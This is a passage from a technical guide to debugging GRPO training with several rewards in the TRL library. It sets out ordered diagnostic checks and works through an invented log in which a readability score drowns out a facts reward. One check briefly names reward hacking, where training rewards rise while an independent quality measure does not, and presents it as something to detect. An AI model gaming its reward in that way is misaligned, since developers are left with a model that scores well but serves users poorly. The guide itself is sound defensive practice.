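The number of calls matters more in large batches. For 64 prompts with eight outputs each, comparing every pair in both orders takes 3,584 calls. If the server handles 256 calls at a time and each takes five seconds, judging takes 70 seconds, while scoring each output alone would take 10 seconds. Running the judge as a separate server, as Wang and colleagues do for Pref-GRPO, lets a developer add capacity without changing the trainer. TRL can run several asynchronous reward functions at the same time,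 so the total wait is close to that of the slowest one.

### Checks in order

The following checks start with the one that takes the least work. A developer can run the second through fifth before the first update, using a single batch from the model.

1. Plot every reward separately. TRL logs each reward's mean and standard deviation under its own name. A total that rises while one of its parts falls is a sign of trouble. A win rate needs a different plot, because its average within a group stays at one half whatever the model learns. Comparing new outputs with those of a fixed earlier checkpoint shows whether the model is improving.

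2. Correlate each reward with the final advantage, after subtracting the group mean from the reward. Three uncorrelated rewards with equal influence should each have a correlation of 0.58. A value near zero means the reward has almost no influence, and a negative value means training is working against it. TRL doesn't list this among its metrics, so the developer has to save each output's rewards and recompute the advantages.

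3. Count the zero-variance groups for each reward. In Liu and colleagues' TRL code, the built-in test for zero variance uses the summed reward, so it misses groups in which correctness is constant but style varies. The standard deviation over the batch is no substitute. If the model always solves half the prompts and never solves the other half, that figure is 0.5, but correctness gives no signal in any group.

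4. Correlate the rewards with each other within groups. A value close to −1 means they nearly cancel, so GRPO may be magnifying noise. A value close to 1 means that two rewards count the same quality twice.

5. Show the judge the same pairs in both orders. A judge that tosses a coin picks the same output in 50% of pairs, and a judge that always picks the first output does so in none. If the judge has no order bias and picks the better output 90% of the time, with independent errors, it agrees with itself in 82% of pairs. Repeating some pairs in the same order separates the two faults. If the judge agrees with itself 90% of the time in the same order but 70% after a swap, the gap comes from the order. This check is worth repeating during training, since the outputs change and may become harder to tell apart.

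6. Track a quality measure that plays no part in training, such as human ratings or a judge from another model family. If the training rewards rise while this measure stays flat or falls, reward hacking is the likely cause. Another automatic measure can share the same blind spot, as the image-quality scores did in the Pref-GRPO experiments, so someone should also read or look at a sample of outputs. TRL can log sample outputs, and a reward function can add its own columns to that table, such as the judge's verdict.

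7. Repeat the run with several seeds. TRL uses seed 42 unless the developer changes it, so simply launching the same script again is not an independent test. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a comparison of two methods with three runs each has a standard error of 1.2 points. A one-point lead then means little.

### Diagnosis of an invented log

The following log is invented. A developer trains a model to summarize articles, sampling eight outputs per prompt and using TRL's default weights and order of aggregation. The facts reward is 1 if the article supports every claim in the summary and 0 otherwise. A pairwise judge supplies win rates, and a formula scores readability from 0 to 10.

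| Invented measurement | Step 0 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 7.10 | 10.11 |
| Facts, average | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Win rate, average | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Readability, average | 5.80 | 8.90 |
| Groups with zero variance in the total | 0% | 0% |
| Groups with zero variance in facts | 30% | 34% |
| Judge's agreement with itself after a swap | 88% | 86% |
| People who prefer the summary to the starting model's | – | 41% |

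The separate averages show that the large increase in total reward comes entirely from readability. Factual accuracy has fallen, and people prefer the starting model's summaries. The flat win rate is not evidence either way. The judge's verdicts are still consistent for most pairs, so order bias is an unlikely explanation. Factual accuracy varies within about two thirds of the groups, which should be enough for the model to learn from.

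The developer therefore goes back to the first batch and computes each reward's correlation with the advantage in the groups where the facts reward varies. In these groups, the facts reward has a correlation of −0.6 with readability and 0.3 with the win rate, while readability and the win rate are uncorrelated.

| Reward | Standard deviation within groups | Correlation with the advantage | The same, with a readability weight of 1/3 |
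|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.46 |
| Win rate | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Readability | 1.20 | 0.87 | 0.29 |

The advantage mostly followed readability from the beginning, and training worked against factual accuracy. The readability score varies three times as much as the facts reward, so the developer tries giving readability a weight of 1/3. Testing this needs no new training, because the advantages can be recomputed from the saved rewards. With the new weight, the advantage correlates positively with all three rewards. Normalizing each reward separately would give almost the same balance, with correlations of 0.45, 0.84 and 0.26. Turning off the division by the standard deviation would not have helped.

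Scale was the main fault, but the two rewards also conflict. If the developer then doubles the weight on the facts reward, its correlation with the advantage rises to 0.80, but readability's falls to −0.10. Before choosing between the rewards, the developer should read summaries that score high on readability and fail the facts check. If these are clear but wrong, the developer could give the readability reward only when the facts are right. If they are hard to follow, the developer needs to replace the readability formula.
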